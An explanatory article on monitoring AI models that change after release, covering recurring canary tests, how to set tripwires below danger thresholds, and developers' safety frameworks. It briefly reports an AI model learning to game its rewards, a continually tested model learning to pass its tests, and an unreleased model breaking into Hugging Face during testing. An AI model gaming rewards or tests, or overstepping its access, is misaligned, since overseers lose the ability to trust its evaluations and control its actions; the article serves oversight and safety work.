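# Monitoring the capabilities of AI models that keep changing after release: recurring tests, alarm thresholds and rollback

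## How released models change, and why their test results go out of date

Capability monitoring after release means repeatedly testing an AI model while people are using it, to find out whether it can now do something dangerous that it could not do when its developer last examined it closely. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text and computer code and, increasingly, operate other software. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, on which their behaviour depends. Before release, developers test a new model for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The results influence whether they release it and with which safeguards. The system people use can later differ from the one the developer tested.

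### What a pre-release result is evidence for

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate the frozen copy and then release it. Freezing keeps the evaluation informative after release, because users get the same model that was tested. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption that, for a given input, every copy of the model produces the same distribution of outputs, no matter who asks or when. If that holds, test results from March are evidence of how the model will behave in September.

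Before release, developers also test versions of the model that they have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) and versions without the safety training, which imitates some of what a determined user might do to the model. A pre-release result therefore covers one set of weights with one set of instructions and tools, plus whatever modified versions the testers tried. An update that adds knowledge or a better tool can take the system outside that range, and the original result will not show this.

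### The ways a served system changes

An update is any change to the served system after release, whether to its weights, memory or skill files, tools or instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT list most of these kinds of change within a few months. In January 2026, the company gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. In May, it changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant and removed an editing tool from it in the same update, but kept the model's name.

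On 10 January 2026 OpenAI lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which control how much the model reasons before it answers, because users preferred faster responses. It accidentally lowered a third, the Extended setting, as well, and restored it on 4 February, 25 days later. More reasoning usually lets a model solve harder problems, so a mistake like this can change what a model can do while its weights and version number stay the same. An accidental increase would have been an unplanned gain in capability.

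Updates also have unintended effects. OpenAI meant one update to its o4-mini model to improve the length of the model's responses, but the company's automated monitoring picked up a rise in content flags. OpenAI withdrew the update in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it.

All of these changes begin with a decision by the developer. Other systems change through use, and Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems into four levels according to where the change is stored:

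| Level | What changes with use | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Not applicable |
| In-context learning | The context window, meaning the text the model can take into account at once | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based learning | An external store: chat memory, documents, or "skills" (saved instructions for a kind of task) | Across sessions, with the weights fixed |
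| Parameter-based learning | The weights themselves, or the way an agent's parts fit together | Across sessions |

Let z<sub>s,t</sub> be the internal state of the system, including its memories and weights, after turn t of session s. The system's answer to an input x is a random draw from a distribution p(· | z<sub>s,t</sub>, x). In a frozen system, the state is always z<sub>0,0</sub>, the state at release, so the distribution of answers depends only on x. At the other levels, the distribution for the same input can be different a week later, but the tests on the released copy sampled only from p(· | z<sub>0,0</sub>, x).

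Real products combine the levels. The work of monitoring depends heavily on whether the learning happens centrally or separately for each user. After a central change to the weights, the developer has one new model to test. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that if every user's copy learns on its own, there will be at least as many models as users. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that testing after each step of adaptation would be ideal, but infeasible where the adaptation is frequent and specific to each user.

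Their definition of continual learning excludes new version releases and fine-tuning by users, on the grounds that neither is continuous or autonomous. That is reasonable for a theory of learning systems, but a developer checking whether the served system has become more dangerous must include both, because new weights can make it more dangerous regardless of who ordered them.

### Composer, a model with a new checkpoint every few hours

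The best-documented case of rapid updating is Composer, a model that writes and edits software for the programming tool Cursor. (SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor in August 2026, and the tool has carried the name Grok Build since 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company retrained the model on its users' reactions. RL is reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes behaviour more likely when it has earned a high score. The cycle runs through five stages:

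1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment, and collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with it.
2. It turns the users' responses into reward signals, which are scores for how well the model did.
3. It calculates from these scores how to adjust all the weights, and adjusts them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
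5. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint, and the next round of data comes from the new version.

The whole process takes about five hours, so at full pace the company can produce four or five checkpoints a day, or up to 144 in a thirty-day month. It works this fast so that the feedback comes from the same model it is training, or almost the same one, which makes a noisy kind of training more stable. In live comparisons on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

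Stage 4 is a test repeated at every update, so the regular testing that capability monitoring needs is evidently practical at this pace. But the test is meant to catch losses in ability. A checkpoint that had become better at breaking into other people's software would pass, perhaps with a higher score than the one before. Jackson and colleagues describe no check for unwanted gains, though they do recount how the model learned to game its rewards. They also describe comparing each checkpoint with the previous version. A hundred changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large one, which is a reason to compare each new checkpoint with a fixed earlier version as well.

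Besides its rapid updates, Cursor has continued to release major versions. It built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available checkpoint from the Chinese company Moonshot, and presented the new model as a substantial improvement over Composer 2. Cursor does not appear to have said whether it still ships checkpoints every five hours.

### How far leading models learn from use in late 2026

Composer is an exception, and so is Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, which the company updated several times a day in 2025, according to Wilf-Townsend. He also wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from 27 October 2026, still describes language models as "largely static" once deployed, as does *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper from the 2026 ICML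 machine-learning conference. The ICML paper introduces a benchmark of new information drawn from news events, changes to software libraries and users' personal histories. Methods that look the information up and methods that train it into the weights both failed on the benchmark in systematic ways.

Laboratories have strong reasons to want models that learn from use after release. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel says that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes into serving users, and complains that almost nothing the models encounter there is used to update their weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026.

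Research on updating models' weights has had mixed results. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tracks invented facts through 20 to 100 later changes to a model's weights. A model trained on a bare statement of a fact could recite it but often could not use it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting and using from 27.4 points to 5.4. As of July, it was undecided whether a model could keep accumulating such facts. In November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model with 27 billion weights had edited its own weights without any training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 points.

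For now, the weights of the leading general-purpose products seem to stay fixed between versions, though public sources do not show whether this is also true of the models that laboratories run internally. The version, instructions, settings, tools and stored memory do change while people are using these products, and most monitoring today has to deal with those changes.

### The argument that evaluations expire

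Fazl Barez describes the general problem in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026). A government testing institute tests a developer's model, M, and writes a report on it. The report is useful because the developer then releases M. If the model keeps learning while people use it, it becomes M′, then M″, and the report no longer describes the model they are using.

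His example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it has only a limited ability to help anyone exploit known security flaws. Some of its users are security researchers, who discuss such flaws for legitimate reasons. CodeBot's weights update on all its conversations, including these, and over six months it becomes more knowledgeable about exploitation, though nobody attacked it or wanted this result.

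A second change happens to CodeBot in the same months. Users, many with honest reasons, object to its refusals, and the model comes to refuse less. A capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best, while a propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. CodeBot has gained a capability if it can now write a working exploit where it used to fail, but only its propensity has changed if it always could and has stopped declining. Either change can hurt people, but they call for different tests, and a capability test that counts refusals as failures will not distinguish between them.

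CodeBot is only a thought experiment. Barez writes that an evaluation of a learning model has a half-life, but he doesn't estimate how long it is, which is the key question. If a capability rises slowly from a level far below the danger threshold (the level at which the model requires stronger safeguards), an old evaluation may stay good enough for a year, but if the tested level was close to the threshold, a single update could take the model past it. In January 2026, Barez judged that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. For models with frozen weights, he takes the evaluation to be valid until the next discrete update, "at which point you evaluate again". That works for two or three big releases a year, but nobody is going to repeat weeks of expert testing for each of 144 checkpoints a month, so outdated evaluations become a problem well before true continual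 learning arrives.

Barez also leaves out stored memory, because a developer can delete a harmful document but nobody can yet reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. He is right that memory is easier to repair, but the difference is smaller for detection. A saved skill file with a working procedure for breaking into a server could also make the system more capable, and someone still has to notice it.

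He sees a problem with his own preferred direction, because a model that is evaluated all the time also learns from the tests and may learn to pass them. A developer can avoid the most direct form of this by testing a separate copy and then discarding it. One remedy he lists is a drift bound, which limits how far the deployed model may move from its evaluated state and requires a new evaluation as soon as it moves further.

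### The terms of capability monitoring

A drift bound requires a measurement that is easy enough to repeat. Suppose CodeBot's developer keeps 100 exploit-writing tasks for this purpose, and the version that passed the last thorough evaluation solved 20 of them. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that each task has the same, independent chance of being solved.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
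|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation | The long, expensive assessment of a dangerous capability, of the kind developers do before release | Security specialists spend three weeks testing CodeBot against realistic networks |
| Canary test | A small, cheap test that the developer repeats on a schedule or at every update, to show whether a capability has moved | CodeBot attempts the 100 tasks at every new checkpoint |
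| Baseline | The canary results of the version that last passed a full evaluation | 20 tasks out of 100 |
| Tripwire | A result, chosen in advance and below the danger threshold, that obliges the developer to act | 30 tasks out of 100 |
| Elicitation | The prompting, tools, attempts and fine-tuning that bring out a model's best performance | CodeBot gets a debugger and ten tries at each task |
| False alarm | An alarm when the capability has not changed by the amount that matters | CodeBot's true success rate is still 20%, and a lucky run reaches 30; this happens in about 1 run in 100 |
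| Power | The probability that a test detects a change of a stated size | If the true rate has risen to 35%, a run reaches the tripwire about 88% of the time |
| Detection delay | The time, or the number of observations, between a change and the alarm | The gain arrives with Monday's checkpoint and the alarm sounds on Friday |

The word "canary" is used in two ways in AI development. In a canary release, engineers give a new version of some software to a small share of users and watch for problems before releasing it to everyone. This can reveal crashes and complaints, but it will probably miss a new ability that nobody in the small group happens to use. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a test put into its files. Developers can use the string to filter those files out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce it has very likely trained on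 the test.

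## Choosing which capabilities to watch and where to set the tripwires

CodeBot's tripwire of 30 tasks out of 100 was given without a reason. A developer who picks the threshold by intuition may set it so high that the alarm comes too late, or so low that the alarm goes off every week. The threshold should depend on the harm the developer wants to prevent, the precision of the test and the time people need to act.

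### From a harm to a danger threshold

Choosing which capabilities to watch starts with a harmful event and works backwards to who would cause it, which step defeats them today, and what a model would have to do to get them past that step. In Meta's Frontier AI Framework, for example, one such event is the complete compromise of a well-protected company network. In the scenario leading to it, software carries out the whole attack, from entering the network to stealing data or demanding a ransom, far more cheaply or quickly than an attacker could today. The capability behind the scenario is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and found concrete scenarios or causal pathways only in Meta's and xAI's.

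A developer can use the chain to decide what to test. A model that improves at a step attackers already manage adds little danger, so the watch list should contain the steps that hold them back. The developer should test a step on that list most often if the model is already close to the danger threshold or if updates are likely to improve its performance. For a coding assistant that trains on its users' work, writing exploits meets both conditions. Its knowledge of how to grow viruses probably changes less between versions, so testing that less often may be enough.

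Developers disagree about which capabilities to watch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but cyberattacks have no threshold of their own. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the February 2026 version removed references to cyberattacks and to radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. A developer who copied Anthropic's list would have no reason to test CodeBot's exploit writing.

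Most danger thresholds are described in words. A model reaches OpenAI's highest cyber tier if, for instance, it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Nobody can test that every week, so the developer needs to know which canary score corresponds to it. The developer can find out by running several models through both the full evaluation and the canary test. Suppose CodeBot's developer has done this, and the weakest model able to carry out a whole intrusion solved 55 of the 100 canary tasks when specialists equipped it as a capable attacker would. The danger threshold on the canary test is then 55.

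Some thresholds are hard to handle this way. Anthropic will consider its automated research threshold met if, for example, the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Such a trend may become clear only after it has begun. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, to serve as tripwires.

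### The gap below the danger threshold

The tripwire must lie far enough below 55 for the developer to act in time. Let D be the danger threshold, g the fastest growth the developer expects, in points per week, and d the delay in weeks between a gain and working safeguards. Let e be the advantage of a skilled outsider's set-up over the developer's own, and m the allowance for measurement error. The tripwire T is then:

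T = D − (g × d) − e − m

The inputs for CodeBot are invented, like the rest of the example.

CodeBot's score has never risen by more than 1.5 points a week. The developer needs up to a week to notice a rise, a week to confirm it, and two weeks to run a full evaluation and strengthen the safeguards. At 1.5 points a week, the score could rise by 6 points in those four weeks.

The developer pays an outside team to spend a month on the same version. With better tools and prompts than the canary test uses, the team gets it to solve 30 tasks instead of 20, so the allowance for better elicitation by outsiders is 10 points.

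**Measurement error.** After these two deductions, the developer must detect a system whose true success rate is 39%. Its score will vary from run to run. With 100 independent tasks, the standard deviation (how far scores typically fall from their average) is √(100 × 0.39 × 0.61), or about 4.9 tasks. If the tripwire is set 9 points below 39%, at 30%, the system will reach it in more than 97 runs out of 100.

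The tripwire is therefore 55 − 6 − 10 − 9 = 30. If CodeBot's true rate reaches 39%, an outsider can already reach 49% with it, and will be able to reach 55% four weeks later, when the new safeguards are working.

Adding the three allowances, which gives a gap of 25 points, is safer than taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a gap of about 15 points and a tripwire of 40. The smaller gap allows for the fact that three worst cases rarely coincide, but the method suits independent errors that are as likely to help as to hurt. Delay and outsiders' ingenuity both increase the real danger.

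The result depends heavily on the growth rate. At 3 points a week, the same delay takes up 12 points and lowers the tripwire to 24. An unchanged CodeBot would reach that score by chance in about 19% of runs. The developer could regain the 6 points by cutting the delay to two weeks, or make the test more precise by adding tasks. A later section works out the cost of adding them. If the baseline had been 32, there would be no room for a tripwire, and the developer would have to treat the threshold as crossed or run a full evaluation at every update. OpenAI has sometimes treated models as past a threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

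By 18 August 2026, OpenAI had paused work on its Astra model because the model might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, the higher of its two danger thresholds. After more evaluations, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it had. Waiting for that confirmation would have delayed the pause by at least two weeks.

The evidence for such margins is poor. OpenAI treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, but does not estimate how much higher the real level may be. Anthropic (2026) says that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Since the company repeated its tests after each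 fourfold increase, a model that had just passed should still have been below the threshold at the next test. But Anthropic could not confidently predict with its methods how much more compute would take a model to the threshold, and it dropped the requirement in October 2024. CodeBot's developer faces the same uncertainty about growth and elicitation, but leaving them out of the calculation would set both at zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

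### Absolute scores, changes and proxies

A tripwire can depend on the score itself, on how much it has changed, or on something easier to count that usually accompanies gains in capability.

| Trigger | Example rule for CodeBot | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Act when the canary score reaches 30 | A sudden jump from 5 to 25, and any gain the tasks do not measure |
| Change from the baseline | Act when the score is 10 points above the baseline | A small gain in a model that was already close to the danger threshold |
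| Proxy | Run a full evaluation after six months, 500 updates or a fourfold increase in training compute | A large gain soon after the last evaluation |

The jump from 5 to 25 in one week matters even though 25 is below the tripwire of 30. That tripwire was based on the assumption that growth would be at most 1.5 points a week, so a 20-point jump means the assumption is false and the tripwire is in the wrong place. A change trigger can thus reveal when the assumptions behind an absolute trigger are wrong.

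It does so only if each new checkpoint is compared with a fixed version. Suppose that CodeBot's developer ships checkpoints at Composer's full pace of 144 a month, and blocks any that scores 15 points above the one before it. Chance differences between two runs would often trigger a much narrower limit. Each checkpoint adds 0.1 points to the true success rate, far below the limit. After 100 checkpoints, or three weeks, the rate has risen from 20% to 30%. After 250, or 52 days, it is 45%, and an outsider with a 10-point advantage has reached the danger threshold.

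Measuring the change from the baseline solves this problem between full evaluations, because the baseline moves only when a version passes one. But scores can still creep up from one full evaluation to the next. If CodeBot passes a full evaluation at 29, the baseline moves to 29 and the change rule allows a score of 38. If it then passes at 38, the rule allows 47. Each full evaluation should catch the danger, but if one is too lenient, later versions will be measured from a baseline that is too high. The absolute tripwire should therefore stay where it is when the baseline moves, unless the developer has new evidence about the danger threshold.

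Proxies are crude, but unlike the other two triggers, they work even when the canary test is broken. Tracking training compute misses new tools, longer thinking time and stores of saved skills. Testing on a calendar schedule treats a month with no updates the same as a month with 144. Counting updates treats a one-line change to the instructions the same as a new set of model weights.

Another candidate is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI suggested on 30 November 2026 that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. It regards perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models and would combine it with other tests. Perplexity would reflect a general improvement that compute figures miss. But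 it would not show whether CodeBot had become better at writing exploits in particular, and giving CodeBot a new debugger would not change its perplexity, so the measure seems best suited to deciding when a full evaluation is due.

The served system can also become more dangerous without changing, if outsiders publish a better way of getting results from it. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve companies at 10% or less for monitoring external changes, such as the falling cost of elicitation. CodeBot's developer could rerun the canary test with any new public set-up that beats its own, and reduce the allowance e if the new set-up becomes part of the test.

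### What developers have promised to do between releases

From 2023, Anthropic's policy used proxy triggers that required the company to repeat its evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. In October 2024, the company extended the three months to six. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, uses neither interval and mentions them only in its changelog.

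Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. Comparing new models with those already analysed, rather than with the previous version, gives some protection against small gains that add up over many updates. But the policy doesn't put a number on "significantly" or require Anthropic to run any particular test at each update.

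Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that has reached a High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was replacing this framework. In November, OpenAI's second framework, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), described a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and from there to the public.

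OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers changes after release. In it, OpenAI writes only that it "may from time to time" conduct "light touch" evaluations at trigger points, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that the risks have materially changed. It commits more firmly to deciding every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

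The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the setup used for CodeBot. The company runs early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold set to flag when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. It reassesses later versions of a released model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. In 2024 the company aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but the 2025 version has no fixed interval.

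In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories undertake three kinds of work after release:

- They run lighter-touch evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. The Code suggests defining these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computation per answer or the tools a model can use.
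- They carry out a full risk assessment again when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish before putting the change on the market.
- They monitor the model on the market, using sources such as user feedback, incident reports and outside research.

The Code also requires safety margins that account for capability gains after the assessment and for under-elicitation, which are two of the three allowances in the CodeBot calculation. The signatory decides how large the margins should be.

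All these rules share a gap, because a developer must reassess a model whose capabilities have materially changed but first has to detect the change. Without regular tests, a developer can sincerely report that it knows of no material change, even after a hundred updates.

### How twelve frameworks scored on evaluation frequency

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores could range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

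One criterion was how often the company commits itself to evaluating its models:

| Score for evaluation frequency | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic |
| 90% | Naver |
| 75% | Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Magic |
| 10% | Google DeepMind |
| 0% | Amazon, Cohere, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |

Anthropic received full marks for specifying both a time interval and a compute interval, but the researchers were scoring version 2.2 of its policy, and the company has since dropped the rule that earned the score. Other companies had also promised evaluations at fixed intervals, Naver every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Microsoft at least every six months. OpenAI's score of zero predates its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The same researchers gave OpenAI 90%, the highest score, for explaining how it draws out a model's best performance, so a company can plan its tests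 carefully without committing to repeat them.

The scores measure written promises. A company would get 0% if it tested every checkpoint without announcing it, and could get 90% if it promised a quarterly test but ran a poor one. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework.

### Change plans for medical devices

Medical device regulators have already dealt with software that changes after approval. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again each time.

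Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, a predetermined change control plan describes the intended modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals. The protocol would fix the test images and the minimum accuracy beforehand. The maker would not release a retrained version that fell short, and would generally need a new application for a change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours as well.

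CodeBot's developer could write a similar plan. It would allow retraining on users' conversations as long as the tools and instructions stayed the same, name the canary test and its tripwire, and require a full evaluation before the developer added any new tool. The developer could then update CodeBot often without weeks of expert testing each time, because the experts would already have examined the procedure.

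The comparison is weaker in two respects. A device's tests check that it still serves its stated purpose well, while a general model's dangerous gains will often be ones its developer did not intend. The FDA also decides whether a manufacturer's limits are good enough, whereas signatories of the EU Code choose their own trigger points. They send their frameworks and reports to the EU's AI Office but do not need its approval before each update.

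### Binding numbers or judgement

Stelling and colleagues argue that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released that July, had exceeded the draft's limits on cyber evaluations, which outsiders could notice only because the draft had contained numbers.

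Judgement can also fail when nobody wants to bend the rules. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that bases monitoring on how capable people expect a model to be will fail when they underestimate it. OpenAI has since made the monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models above a set level of capability, which requires roughly 20% more computation.

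Anthropic's experience supports the case against fixing tests in advance. The company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and says it extended the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It also found that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger an alarm well before the real danger. Since late 2024 it has relied on a reasoned case instead of prespecified evaluations. These are good reasons not to freeze a full evaluation for years, but they apply less to a canary test, which takes little enough effort to run on time and is useful only if it stays the same between comparisons.

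Incentives are a harder problem. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. A binding number doesn't remove that incentive, because a developer can still test with poor prompts or too few attempts and truthfully report a score below the limit. Outside checks would help, but none of the twelve companies scored above 25% for letting third parties vet its evaluation protocols.

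A smaller consequence for reaching the tripwire also helps. If CodeBot's developer has to pause the product at 30 tasks, everyone involved will want a score below 30. The developer has much less reason to hide the result if it only has to hold back further updates and begin a full evaluation. The score then determines when experts must investigate, and the experts judge whether what they find is dangerous. The developer should remain free to move the tripwire when it learns more, provided that it publishes its reasons and makes the change before the next score comes in.

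## Building a canary test that tracks a dangerous capability

The reliability of CodeBot's tripwire of 30 depends on the 100 tasks used to measure it. They have to be quick enough to run at every update, and their score has to rise whenever the full evaluation's score would. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* pairs tests in this way. Its automated "scalable evaluations" have thresholds that the company sets in advance, and slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model, check the automated results. OpenAI first warned publicly about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments and more than three weeks before the confirmation.

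### Breaking the capability into steps

OpenAI's tests for biological weapons follow five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. CodeBot's developer could divide exploit writing into finding a flaw in a program, writing an input that triggers it, using the flaw to take control of the program, and making the attack work despite the usual defences.

An attacker must complete every step, so if the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose CodeBot succeeds at each of the first three steps 90% of the time and at the fourth 10% of the time. It then completes the whole chain in about 7% of attempts. Raising its success rate on the fourth step to 50% raises its rate for the whole chain to about 36%, but its average score over the four steps rises only from 70% to 80%. Most of the canary tasks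 should therefore test the step where the model still usually fails.

Those tasks may be too slow to run every day. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) looked for quick questions that could predict how well a model does on long tasks. They used 14 models and four benchmarks that test a model as an agent, for instance by having it repair real software. From 19 cheaper tests, they picked the 100 questions whose results best predicted each benchmark's score. When they predicted each model's score from the other 13, they were off by 3.8 points on average, at less than 1% of the cost of running the full benchmarks.

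That would be accurate enough to be useful for CodeBot, but the method can choose questions that don't test the capability being tracked. Of the 100 questions it chose for SWE-bench Verified, a text-only test of software repair, 65 required understanding images. Visual puzzles happened to separate the leading models well, while most models could already answer the coding questions. Such a proxy works across 14 different models because a strong model tends to be strong at everything. The proxy score would probably not change if the only thing CodeBot learned from its users was how to write exploits.

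Multiple-choice exams show a similar pattern. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), questions on high-school government and politics were among the best at separating models, and those on college mathematics and abstract algebra were among the worst. It therefore seems safer to have security specialists decide which tasks belong in the pool, and to use statistics only to choose among those tasks.

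### Checking the prediction

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much AI helps people do harm, proposes that a safe stand-in task should first predict results on similar tasks. Its example of a passing mark is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning that the stand-in explains more than a quarter of the variation. That is a low bar for a tripwire, because at an R² of 0.25 the typical error is still 87% as large as it would be from always guessing the average.

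A method that predicts scores well for old models may also fail for the next one. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of predicting a full benchmark score from a few items, on 19 benchmarks. All of them relied on the new model resembling the old ones, and they became much less accurate for models stronger than those used to build them. A dangerous gain would make CodeBot stronger than those earlier models too, so predictions of its score could become less accurate.

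The check should therefore build the prediction from older, weaker checkpoints and test it on the newest, strongest ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) did this for 27 models, predicting each one's results from models released earlier and a few of its own scores. Those few scores helped more than adding more old models did, which is a reason to run a small part of the full evaluation occasionally.

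Suppose that on five older checkpoints, CodeBot's full-evaluation score was about 1.1 times its canary score plus 1.6. A stronger, unreleased model then scores 31 on the canary test, which predicts a full-evaluation score of 36, but the specialists measure 44. Because the prediction is 8 points too low for a model close to the tripwire, the developer needs harder canary tasks or a lower tripwire.

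Checkpoints of one model also differ in narrower ways than models from different companies do. To check whether the canary test detects such narrow changes, the developer could fine-tune a private copy of CodeBot on exploit writing alone. If the score on the full evaluation rises and the canary score does not, the canary test is mostly measuring general ability.

### Why the tasks must be hard, and how hard

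Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

The discrimination, a, measures how sharply success depends on ability. If the model succeeds with probability p, one attempt provides a² × p(1 − p) of information about its ability. This is largest when p is 50%, which happens when the task's difficulty equals the model's ability. The table below takes a = 1 and shows what happens to five kinds of task when ability rises by one unit or by three.

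| Chance of success now | p(1 − p) | After a gain of 1 unit | After a gain of 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 3% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 23% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 73% | 95% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 96% | 99% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.6% | 99.9% |

A task the model passes 50% of the time provides 25 times as much information about its current ability as one it passes 1% or 99% of the time. Tasks with pass rates of 10% and 90% are equally informative about current ability, but a one-unit gain in ability raises the first rate by 13 points and the second by only 6. A test for gains should therefore include more tasks the model usually fails than tasks it usually passes.

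The test also needs some tasks that the model has never solved. They contribute almost nothing at first, but they matter after a large gain, when the model already solves nearly all the middling tasks. If ability rises from three units above its starting point to five, tasks that began with a 50% chance of success go from 95% to 99%, while those that began at 1% go from 17% to 60%. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, simulated a training run with 50 checkpoints and found that very easy items were the most informative at the start and very difficult ones at the end.

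The usual methods for shortening a test remove tasks that don't distinguish between existing models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals and truthfulness in 192 models and removed every item on which all the models did the same. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise discards items with almost no variation. This makes sense for comparing existing models, but a developer who did the same for a canary test would delete the tasks most likely to reveal a new capability.

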